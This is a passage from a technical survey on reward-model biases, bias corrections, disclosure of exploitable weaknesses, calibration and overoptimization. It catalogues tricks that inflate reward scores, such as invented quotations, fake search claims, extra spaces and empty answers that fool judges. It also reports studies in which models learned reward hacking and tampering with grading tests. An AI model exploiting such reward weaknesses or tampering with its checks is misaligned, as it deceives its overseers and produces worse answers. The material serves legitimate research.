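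In the last test, Fein and colleagues checked whether reward models favor the style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, they measured how probable each answer was under one language model compared with nine others, then correlated this relative probability with the reward score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (correlations of 0.18 to 0.37). The reward models' own base models don't explain this pattern, since Skywork's two Qwen-based reward models both had higher correlations with Llama 3.1 8B than with the models they were built on.

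This is weaker evidence of a bias than the other tests provide. The researchers didn't hold quality fixed, and text typical of Qwen2.5 may be better than text typical of Llama 2. They also pooled the correlations over prompts, so the correlations don't show which answer to a given prompt would score higher.

### What corrections can and can't remove

One way to correct a bias is to leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores afterward. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fit a smooth curve through a large set of scored answers to estimate the average score at each length, written $\hat r(\ell)$. The corrected gap between two answers is then

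$$\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \big(r_1 - r_2\big) - \big(\hat r(\ell_1) - \hat r(\ell_2)\big)$$

A length correction can subtract the average score difference between answers of different lengths. If 400-word answers score 0.5 points more than 200-word answers on average, a 400-word answer must score more than 0.5 points higher to rank above a 200-word answer after correction. The method needs no training, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. It raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models and reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.29 to 0.02. It also adapts to the scale of each model's scores, unlike a fixed penalty per character, which had no effect on one model's ranking of chatbots and made another's worse.

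The method assumes that quality doesn't depend on length in the data used for the curve. If longer answers really are better in that data, the method lowers their scores unfairly. It can also miss a bias that appears only among answers to the same prompt. In the example with prompts A and B, a straight line fitted to the four points is flat, so a correction based on that line would change nothing and the longer answers would still win. Fein and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind when they used corrected reward models to select answers.

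Their own correction works inside the reward model. They take the average internal state for padded answers, subtract the average for short ones, and scale the result to a direction $p$ of length 1. They then remove that direction from the internal state $h$ of every new answer:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

In a scalar classifier whose final layer has weights $w$, the correction changes the score by $-(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$, so it matters only to the extent that $w$ has a component along $p$.

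The correction worked well for length and hedging. Ai2's accuracy with padded right answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy with short ones barely changed. The improvement for Skywork's main V2 model, from 67.7% to 69.8%, was too small to be significant. The DeBERTa model's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, as expected if its apparent accuracy came from length. The average penalty for hedging shrank to within four points of zero for every model. Results for answer order were mixed, with large improvements for the DeBERTa model and little or no change for some others. Applying all three corrections at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

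A correction can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured how well the label a reward model preferred correlated with how often the model was right. Removing the "confidence" directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama version.

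The correction did not work for agreement with users. On math questions that Ai2's model would otherwise get wrong, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 96% of the time before the correction and 28% after. Its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%. The model's internal states look much alike whether it agrees with a correct user or a mistaken one, so no single direction in them separates flattery from taking good advice.

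Fein and colleagues put model style in the same category, but their evidence is weaker. A classifier detected style from the models' internal states with a score of 0.66 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. After they removed one direction, the score fell to about 0.54 for four of the five models, much as it did for length.

### The figures a model card should report

| Figure | How to obtain it | Meaning of the sign |
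|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation with length | Score many answers per prompt from a named policy | Positive: longer answers score higher |
| Change in accuracy when the right answer is padded | Keep the wrong answer the same | Negative: padding costs the right answer wins |
| Easy minus Hard on RM-Bench, with all nine comparisons | Run the public test | Positive: elaborate style helps |
| Average score gap for bold text, lists, emojis and similar features | Remove only the feature from the answer | Positive: the feature adds points |
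| Change in accuracy when the right answer is hedged | Add a fixed phrase to the right answer | Negative: hedging costs the right answer wins |
| Change in accuracy when the right option moves from last to first | Reorder the options in the question | Positive: the first position helps |
| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | Use questions the model otherwise gets right | No sign; the ideal is 0% |

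Each figure should come with the number of test items. With 200 edited pairs, a win rate near 50% is accurate to within about seven points, which is enough to detect most of the preferences Zhang and colleagues found. Finding pairs to edit mostly requires counting features of the text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures formatting by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and double asterisks (the Markdown code for bold text).

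Developers should report the figures separately for at least chat, math, code, factual questions and safety, and should keep the signs when they average over prompts. If the figures are pooled, a model that favors length in chat and penalizes it in math could appear to have no length bias. Results can differ widely even when both sets of questions have clear right answers. With Ai2's model, a hedged right answer beat a confident wrong one 35% of the time in grade-school math and 57% of the time on general knowledge. The model favored agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion 76% of the time in math and 50% on general knowledge. Someone using it to train a math tutor would need the math figures, and would probably want to correct the penalty for hedging first.

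## What other weaknesses can be exploited, and should they be published?

A feature of an answer is exploitable if it raises the answer's score while making the answer worse. Tests for length, formatting and hedging check only features that people already suspected, so they can miss other weaknesses in a reward model.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a program that searches for such features and describes them in plain English. (Atticus Wang, the first author, is a different person from Zhilin Wang, who tested Skywork's models on JudgeBench.)

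### A definition that a program can check

The researchers call any feature that a sentence can describe an attribute, $A$. To test an attribute, a language model rewrites an ordinary answer as lightly as possible so that it has the attribute. The reward model scores both versions, and another language model, the judge, picks the better one. This gives two averages over many prompts:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with }A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without }A})\big]$$

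$$J(A) = \text{share of pairs in which the judge prefers } y_{\text{with }A}$$

A tie counts as half. The attribute is a bias if it gains points on average ($R(A) > 0$) but the judge thinks it makes the answer worse more often than better ($J(A) < 0.5$). Spelling mistakes don't qualify if the reward model deducts points for them, nor does a useful example if the judge likes it too.

Because $R(A)$ is an average, it can hide a bias that exists only on some prompts. On a broad mix of prompts, Skywork's main V2 model showed no preference for lists, but it strongly preferred them when users asked for how-to guides. The program therefore searches one topic at a time.

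### The search, step by step

1. The researchers write 20 topics, such as Python debugging, medical advice and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory. Language models turn each topic into many user prompts.
2. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
3. A language model compares answers to the same prompt and suggests features that go with high scores. It sees the scores upside down, so it is looking for what seems to be wrong with the "worst" answers. Its instructions don't mention reward model biases, since it might then just list the known ones. After merging similar suggestions, the program keeps 64.
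4. The program measures $R(A)$ and $J(A)$ for each candidate on 16 or 32 prompts and keeps the 16 with the best combinations of high $R$ and low $J$.
5. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, and the program measures again. After five rounds it has tried 320 candidates and keeps ten.
6. The survivors go through a stricter test on new prompts, with rewriting models from three companies. The researchers remove duplicates and harmless features by hand, then run a final test on prompts that played no part in the search.

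The variations in step 5 can lead to features that none of the original answers contained. One search, on questions about the assistant's political opinions, began with a single answer that happened to contain a typo:

| Round | Attribute | $R(A)$ | $J(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
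| 3 | Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalized typos and repeated words but rewarded extra spaces, which the judge almost always disliked. Wang and colleagues also found that five rounds of search gave better results than a single round of 320 candidates, but they ran each version only once.

### What the search found in Skywork's main V2 model

The search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 candidates passed the final test. To pass, a candidate had to show a statistically significant effect on both the reward model and the judge with at least two of the three rewriting models.

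The reward for triple spaces also appeared on most other topics that call for ordinary conversational text. Invented details are a more serious problem. On questions about events that never happened, the search flagged short quotations attributed to named officials. In one example, the original answer said it couldn't provide information about a newspaper's corrections, and the rewritten answer added a denial from an editor-in-chief who doesn't exist. The researchers then tested a broader attribute, false but plausible details about the event, which raised the score by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size corresponds to a 93% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scored answer, but the judge preferred the version with false details only 16% of the time.

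A weakness also matters more if a policy's ordinary answers often exploit it. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so best-of-N would have no such answer to select and a policy in training would rarely discover the trick. Another candidate, a false claim to have just searched for the information, appeared in about 15% of answers about made-up events. If that rate held for every prompt, 92% of best-of-16 sets would include at least one such answer. A published list of weaknesses should therefore report how often ordinary answers exploit each one, next to $R(A)$ and $J(A)$.

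### How far to trust the list

The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so $J(A)$ measures that model's preferences. Few people would disagree with it about fake quotations. But another of the 17 candidates was the suggestion of a mental health professional to people who might be distressed about a conspiracy theory, which some readers would consider kind and others condescending. Having people judge a sample of pairs for each attribute would help. The prompts were also synthetic, and real users may ask different things. A rewriting model can also change more than the attribute, although using three such models reduces this risk.

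The list is also incomplete. To see what the program misses, the researchers planted known biases in a reward model, such as a bonus for opening with "Sure". The step that suggests candidates worked best when many answers had the feature and many didn't, and did worse when the feature was rare. It can't find a weakness that has no plain description. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), a Skywork V2 model gave 20.75 points to a jumble of code and words from several languages, and 18.50 to GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. A card that lists few or no weaknesses is not evidence that the reward model has no others.

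### Explaining individual scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. The explainer first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. It then proposes several of its own, and another model tests each one with two edits. If the explanation is "friendly tone", for example, the model adds that tone to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first answer's score rises and the second's falls. The explainer then trains on which explanations passed, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

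For a small Skywork V2 model, 41% of the best explainer's explanations passed both edits, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. On two older reward models, the best explainers reached 48% and 45%. Most explanations fail, so a developer would have to test each one before putting it on a model card.

He et al. derived six suspicious patterns from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, one of the older models. Some are familiar, such as padding and polished wording. Others include repeating the user's details back and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges, such as "80–90% confidence", with no calculation behind them. A language model helped choose which patterns looked unrelated to quality, and this is weaker evidence of harm than comparing edited answers.

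The researchers then added these patterns to the worse answers in a preference dataset and trained the reward models further. Scores on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, rose from 70.2 to 78.7 for RM-Mistral-7B but only from 76.9 to 78.0 for the Skywork model. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data produced 60% to 70% of the gain for all three reward models. On a second test, of biases in judging, the data with the added patterns made more of a difference for the two older models. Finding a weakness can help a developer fix it, but a developer who reports a fix should also report the gain from training on the same amount of ordinary data.

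### Generative judges that approve empty answers

Generative reward models can fall for crude tricks even though they write out their reasoning. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and had to determine whether the two answers matched. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had learned to write only the kind of phrase that introduces a solution, and the judge kept approving them.

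The team then gave a range of judges ten empty or formulaic answers, including a blank space, punctuation marks and stock openings. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B approved them 66% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 51%. GPT-4o approved 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 less than 1%, though o1 approved one of the answers 11% of the time on another set of questions. Larger open models weren't more reliable, as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 approved only 9%. Asking the judges to reason step by step didn't reliably lower the approval rates and sometimes raised them.

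An ordinary benchmark would miss this weakness because its wrong answers are real attempts at the question. To fix it, the researchers took 20,000 questions from the training data of an existing judge, had a model answer them, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labeled it wrong. After training on these examples along with the original 160,000, a 7-billion-parameter judge approved none of the ten empty answers on the same questions and still agreed closely with people on normal answers. Users who can't retrain a judge can instead leave the question out of its prompt, which also reduced the problem substantially.

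### The case for publishing

A user who knows about a weakness can guard against it. Collapsing repeated spaces before scoring takes one line of code. Invented quotations are harder to filter automatically, but a developer who knows the reward model favors them can check the policy's outputs for them during training, penalize them, or choose another reward model.

Users can't get this information from general research, because weaknesses differ between models. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a reward model that preferred answers containing the keyword "AI" in 76.9% of pairs with otherwise similar content. Skywork's reward model and three others more often preferred the answers without it.

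People could misuse a published list of weaknesses. A company that sells training data might learn how to get poor text past a buyer's filter, or a chatbot developer might raise its score in a comparison that uses a public reward model. But secrecy offers little protection when the weights are public. Wang and colleagues' search requires only the reward model's scores, and they have released the code. Someone with a financial motive can run it, but most honest users won't take the time. Secrecy would help more if outsiders couldn't query the reward model freely.

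An ordinary policy in training doesn't need a list either. It finds weaknesses by trial and error, whether or not anyone has described them.

### Could a list teach models to exploit it?

The more serious objection is that language models train on internet text, including model cards and research papers. The forum essay *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous* argues that public descriptions of reward model loopholes and failed audits together form an "adversarial manual" for later models, but it includes no experiment to test this. Another post, *consider keeping your threat models private*, bases a similar warning on an experiment at Anthropic.

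In that experiment, reported in the preliminary study *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on made-up documents about Claude. One set described Claude as often engaging in reward hacking and the other as never doing so, but neither included examples of the behavior. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. When the researchers gave a smaller model realistic further training, the increases in the worst behavior, such as tampering with the tests that grade its code, almost entirely disappeared, though some weaker effects remained.

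*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the case of a model card that discloses weaknesses. The researchers wanted a model whose hidden goal they knew, so that teams of auditors could practice finding it. They generated 522,670 documents about 52 fictional reward model biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and a penalty for advice to see a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku first on the documents, then on example answers that exploited 47 of the biases, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded the same 47 but never the other five.

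| Stage of training | Exploits the 47 rewarded biases | Exploits the 5 unrewarded biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

These are shares of the answers in which a bias could apply. They don't start at zero because some recipes contain chocolate anyway.

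Training the model on documents about the biases made little difference to how much it exploited them. But once further training rewarded it for exploiting some of the biases, it also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents. Models not trained on the documents did this much less. The table may understate the effect of the documents alone, because the researchers began each one with a special tag that reduced its effect on ordinary chat. In a version without the tag, exploitation rose after training on the documents.

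In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and documents (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They used DPO in place of the example answers and reinforcement learning, and exploitation again spread to the unrewarded biases. When they trained only on example answers, exploitation of those biases fell. They suspect this was because imperfect filtering left in some answers that didn't exploit the biases when they could have. Marks and colleagues' model also exploited new biases described in its prompt, but the Llama model did so only slightly more than in control tests.

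### How far this applies to real model cards

The training text was far longer than any model card. Hu and colleagues used about 150 million tokens of documents that promote reward hacking, equal to 50,000 cards of 3,000 tokens each. Most of the effect appeared within the first 59 million tokens, or about 20,000 cards. In both Anthropic experiments, the documents came in a concentrated block late in training, whereas a real card would be a tiny part of a huge collection of other text.

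Marks and colleagues also deliberately trained the model to exploit biases. They generated the example answers by instructing a model to maximize its reward model score, and in later training they rewarded each exploited bias directly. They did not use real reward models in this later stage because those penalize answers that exploit the fictional biases.

In one respect, however, a real card could carry more risk than the fictional documents, because the weaknesses it lists are real and a policy that tried them while training with that reward model would be rewarded. If a base model's training data includes many discussions of a popular reward model's flaws, a policy later trained from that base with the same reward model might find one flaw by chance and then try the others sooner than it otherwise would. Describing the flaws as errors may not prevent this. Marks and colleagues' model learned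 to exploit biases even though the documents emphasized that those biases did not reflect what users want.

Published research can influence models even when no one deliberately adds it to their training data. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports signs that earlier alignment papers affected model behavior in some of its evaluations. But people discussed those papers far more widely than they would a typical model card.

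The benefit to users therefore seems larger than the added risk, at least for today's downloadable reward models. Publicly listed weaknesses are also the easiest to watch for. A developer can stop a run when a policy starts adding fake quotations, but only if somebody is checking for them. The balance could change if an experiment with a realistic amount of text showed that policies exploit listed weaknesses much more than unlisted ones. A researcher could test this by mixing a few hundred copies of a card into ordinary training data, then training policies with the reward model it describes.

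### Options between silence and full publication

An outsider who finds a weakness can tell the developer privately before publishing it. Security researchers do this with software flaws, often with a 90-day deadline, so that the company can prepare a fix. A reward model's developer could use the time to retrain the model. But a new version doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded, or the policies they have trained with them. The developer usually doesn't know who those people are, so the only way to reach them all is to publish. It makes sense to delay publication briefly after telling the developer, but the developer shouldn't be able to extend the delay by not responding.

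In a staged release, the developer immediately publishes a general description of the weakness, the size of its effect and a workaround, but withholds the exact text that triggers it. This suits gibberish and stock phrases, which someone could copy and paste. Users lose little, because they may not need the exact text to fix the problem. Zhao and colleagues kept their ten test answers out of the 20,000 repair examples, and the repair still worked on those answers. Invented details and padding have no exact text to withhold, so a vague description would only make the weakness harder to test for.

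Developers can also publish test code that adds a feature to answers and measures the change in score. Users can run it on their own prompts, and again after fine-tuning the reward model. The code could include a standard marker so that language model developers know to leave it out of their training data, although this depends on their cooperation. A full search is expensive because of the judge, and that cost limited Wang and colleagues to a single family of reward models. Checking for a known weakness is much cheaper. For example, a script that triples the spaces in a user's own answers and compares the scores doesn't need a judge.

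## Are the scores calibrated?

A reward model can rank answers well and still give scores that mislead the people who use them. Researchers call good scores "calibrated", but they use the word for at least three properties:

- The gap between two scores matches the chance that the higher-scored answer is really better.
- Equally good answers get similar scores.
- Answers that express high confidence score well only if the confidence is justified.

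A reward model can have one of these properties without the others, so users learn very little from a model card that only describes the scores as calibrated.

### Score gaps and the chance of being right

The Bradley–Terry formula turns any score gap into a probability, and anyone with labeled pairs can test it. The tester calculates the confidence that each gap implies, from 50% for equal scores to nearly 100% for a large gap, and sorts the pairs into bins by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

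$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here is a made-up example with 1,000 pairs:

| Bin | Pairs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 98% | 86% | 12 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 9.4 points. A reliability curve, which plots accuracy against confidence, is more informative because it shows that this model is overconfident, especially where its confidence is highest.

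A low ECE can hide problems. If a model is overconfident in math and underconfident in chat, pooling the two can cancel out the errors. A model that implied 76% confidence in every ranking and was right 76% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't help anyone decide which rankings to trust.

On Skywork's v0.2 card, the 8-billion-parameter model gives the right and wrong answers to the word problem about apples scores of 13.69 and −9.19, and the 27-billion-parameter model gives them 0.56 and −8.50. The smaller model's scores imply odds of about 8.6 billion to one in favor of the right answer, which no realistic test could confirm. Even a perfect record on 1,000 similar pairs would only show that the error rate is probably below 0.3%. The training loss helps explain such gaps. If the labels for some kind of pair never disagree, widening the gap always lowers the loss,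 so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

One easy problem can't show that either model is overconfident in general. If the 8-billion-parameter model is overconfident, a user could correct it with temperature scaling, which *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes as rescaling a model's raw outputs with a single number, T, fitted on labeled data. For pairs, this means dividing every gap by T, which leaves the rankings unchanged. If the models were right on 99% of pairs with gaps like the one above, T would be about 5 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger one. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises.

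A correction fitted on one policy's answers may fail on another's. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models consistently overestimated the chance of reaching a correct answer, especially when a weaker policy wrote the steps or the problems were harder. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so a developer who relies on these probabilities would have to check them again during training.

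### Calibration on RewardBench 2

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. It left out the Ties subset and converted the four scores for each prompt into probabilities that each answer is the best. The best-calibrated models tended to be the most accurate, but the correlation was imperfect.

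Some of this correlation is built into the measure. Suppose a reward model always puts nearly 100% on one of the four answers and is right 80% of the time. Its confidence is 20 points too high for that answer and 20 points too low for the other three combined. Averaged over the four answers, these gaps give an ECE of 10 points, half the error rate. For very confident models, ECE mostly reflects accuracy. The same effect may partly explain the results in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), where ECE on RewardBench fell from 26.7% for a Qwen baseline to 5.2% for the best trained model while accuracy rose from 69.6% to 90.9%. Fitting a temperature for each model before comparing them would help separate calibration from accuracy.

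Calibration correlated with accuracy most strongly on Focus and Safety and least strongly on Math and Precise Instruction Following. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because quality is more a matter of degree in the first two domains. But they compute one ECE over all 1,763 prompts, of which Focus and Safety supply 945 and the other two supply 343. Accuracy on the larger domains would correlate more strongly with that ECE for this reason alone.

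The paper's appendix also prints a formula that divides one raw score by the sum of the scores, without exponentiating them first. For Skywork's apple problem, this would give the right answer a "probability" of 304%. It is probably an error in the text, not the code, since the paper treats such scores as logarithms elsewhere, but it is a good reason to publish the code with any calibration figure.

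### Equally good answers

The Ties section of RewardBench 2 has 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Malik and colleagues combine two tests into a weighted score. All the right answers must score higher than all the wrong ones, and the margin between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. These made-up scores show the difference:

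| Reward model | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) | Margin | Spread of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 9.0 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Both models pass the first test, but only A passes the second. A policy trained on B's scores would learn to answer "red" almost every time, even though the other colors are just as correct.

The overall ranking is a poor guide to this property. Skywork's main V2 model leads the benchmark but scores 81.2 on Ties, compared with 90.6 for a version of the judge LMUnit. Skywork's 4-billion-parameter Qwen version and Ai2's 70-billion-parameter model have almost the same overall score (75.5 and 76.1), but their Ties scores are 67.4 and 88.3.

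A good Ties score doesn't mean the score gaps match real probabilities. Multiplying all of A's scores by ten would also multiply the margin and the spread by ten, so A would still pass both tests, but its score gaps would imply far more confidence.

### Why scale matters in training

In reinforcement learning, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If β is 0.5 and two answers start out equally likely but their scores differ by 1, doubling the scores raises the final odds between them from 7.4:1 to 55:1, without changing ranking accuracy. Replacing one reward model with another while keeping the same β may therefore change the training a great deal. On the apple problem, Skywork's smaller model gives a gap 2.5 times as large as its larger model does. If that ratio were typical, switching to the smaller model would have the same effect as cutting β by 60%. The spread of the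 scores also affects how fast the policy learns.

Fixed cutoffs have a similar problem. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) points out that reward scores are often unbounded or need separate normalization for each dataset, which makes it hard to set one cutoff that works everywhere. A cutoff of 5 would accept the right answer about apples when one Skywork model scores it and reject the same answer when the other does.

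Normalization can fix the scale, but each method has side effects. Some training algorithms, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), subtract the average score for each prompt and divide by the spread, so doubling every score makes no difference. But two answers that score 3.00 and 3.02 end up as far apart as two that score 1 and 9, so the policy may learn from meaningless differences. Another method replaces each score with the answer's rank among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. Ranks are comparable across prompts, but they discard the size of the gaps between scores. *InfAlign* (2024) calls a reward model calibrated if its scores match these ranks, and found large deviations on most of ten test prompts.

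A developer can also train a reward model so that each score has a meaning on its own. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used 186,000 real conversations in which the user's reaction, such as a complaint or a thank-you, indicated how good the answer was. Its score runs from 1 to 4 and estimates how satisfied the user will be. After the researchers fitted a correction on half of a benchmark, larger score gaps went with higher accuracy on the other half.

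But a score that predicts user satisfaction well can still be a bad guide to safe behavior, because users can be dissatisfied with a safe answer. The researchers corrected 572 examples in which people had reacted badly to a justified refusal. Without those corrections, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

### Confident wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models prefer answers that claim to be certain. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from RewardBench and compared high numbers (7 to 10) with low ones (0 to 3). ArmoRM and a second model consistently preferred the high number on otherwise identical answers, whether good or bad. Fein and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer reward models, which often stop preferring a correct answer when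 a hedging phrase is added to it.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first trains the reward model further to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The second leaves the reward model unchanged. It scores the answer without its confidence statement and compares that score with a running average. Stated confidence then raises the score if the answer is above average and lowers it if the answer is below. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The last column is the chance that a random right answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one.

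| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | Right answer more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 20.8 | 58.9% |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 58.2% |
| PPO with prompts that ask for confidence | 77.5% | 22.2 | 51.1% |
| Same prompts, retrained reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 | 55.7% |
| Same prompts, adjusted scores | 77.0% | 4.6 | 58.4% |

Ordinary PPO didn't make calibration worse here, partly because accuracy rose. Calibration got worse when the training prompts asked for a confidence level and the uncorrected reward model scored the responses. Both remedies lowered the ECE, but with either one, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than it did before training. The policies seem mostly to have learned to state lower confidence overall.

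Accuracy barely differed among the PPO runs, so a user who looked only at benchmark results would miss the difference in how well the policies' stated confidence is calibrated. One weakness of the score adjustment is that it compares scores across prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't make comparable. A good answer on a low-scoring topic could therefore count as below average.

When a program can check the answers, developers can reward accurate confidence directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that this improved calibration much more than prompting the model to think about its uncertainty, while accuracy was similar.

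### Estimates of the reward model's own uncertainty

Two answers can get nearly equal scores because people disagree about them or because the reward model was trained on too few similar examples. More training data helps only in the second case. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) criticizes ordinary reward models for returning a single number that captures neither kind of uncertainty.

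The usual remedy is an ensemble, which is several reward models or several scoring layers on top of one language model. The average of their scores is the reward, and the spread indicates uncertainty. Before using the spread, the developer has to remove arbitrary offsets between the members' scores. Suppose three members score the same two answers 1 and 0, 5 and 4, and 9 and 8. All three score the first answer 1 point higher, yet the standard deviation for each answer is 4. *RewardUQ* (2026) addresses this with a penalty that keeps each member's scores centered on zero.

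*RewardUQ* compared ensembles with methods that need less compute, and none was best in every case. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method. Expected calibration error (ECE) stayed below 10 points in the cases it examined closely, but the researchers had chosen settings partly for low ECE on validation data. They didn't use the results to train policies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) likewise found that performance varies across datasets, though existing methods usually pick out more reliable scores than random selection. An ensemble can also be confident in a wrong score, because members trained on the same preference data may all learn the same error.

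### What to publish

A reliability curve for each domain, with the number of pairs in each bin, would help users most. If a bin has 100 pairs, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points. That level of precision for five bins in each of five domains would take 2,500 labeled pairs. The developer should also test how often the model scores the more confident version of an answer higher, both when the answer is right and when it is wrong.

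To judge the scale of the scores, users need their range and the typical gap between two answers to the same prompt, measured on a named policy. They also need to know whether the code normalizes the scores and, if so, the exact formula. An entry could read: "On answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 98% of raw scores fall between −12 and 15, and two answers to the same prompt differ by 3.0 on average. Dividing gaps by 2 in chat and by 4 in math gives calibrated probabilities." Someone who trained with β = 0.05 on a previous reward model, whose typical gap on the same answers was 1.5, would know to start at about β = 0.1 because the new gap is twice as large.

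## What happens when a reward model is optimized hard?

An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so choosing the highest-scoring answer selects for both. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 answers then scores about 2.5 points above average, but its quality is only 1.25 points above average. The other 1.25 points are error. In general, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is

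$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

The best of 1,000 answers would score about 4.6 points above average, again half quality and half error. Random error like this makes optimization less efficient, but quality keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) attributes the eventual fall in quality mainly to a different problem. Optimization leads to answers unlike those in the preference data, and the reward model makes larger errors on them. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep adding points for length after extra length has stopped helping.

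### The original curves

Measuring the fall requires a huge number of quality judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them, optimized a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. They measured how far the policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

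$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. A larger α means faster improvement at first, and a larger β means an earlier peak. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence, the gain has fallen to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

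Larger proxy reward models and more preference data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold scores as stopping the training early, although this may depend on the experiment's settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO, which has no separate reward model. In that paper's experiments, correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization.

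### How to express optimization pressure

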